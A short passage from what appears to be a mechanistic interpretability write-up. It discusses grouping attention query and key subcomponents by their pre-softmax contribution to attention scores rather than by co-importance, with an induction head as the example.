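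If we counted two subcomponents as related whenever both are important somewhere in the same text, we would detect the induction head, but we would also link 1.attn.k:329, which is important almost everywhere, to nearly every other subcomponent. A better rule for queries and keys might use the amount that each pair adds to the attention score. Bushnaq and colleagues already use this amount to match individual pairs, but not to form groups. It is measured before the softmax, so saturation doesn't hide it.
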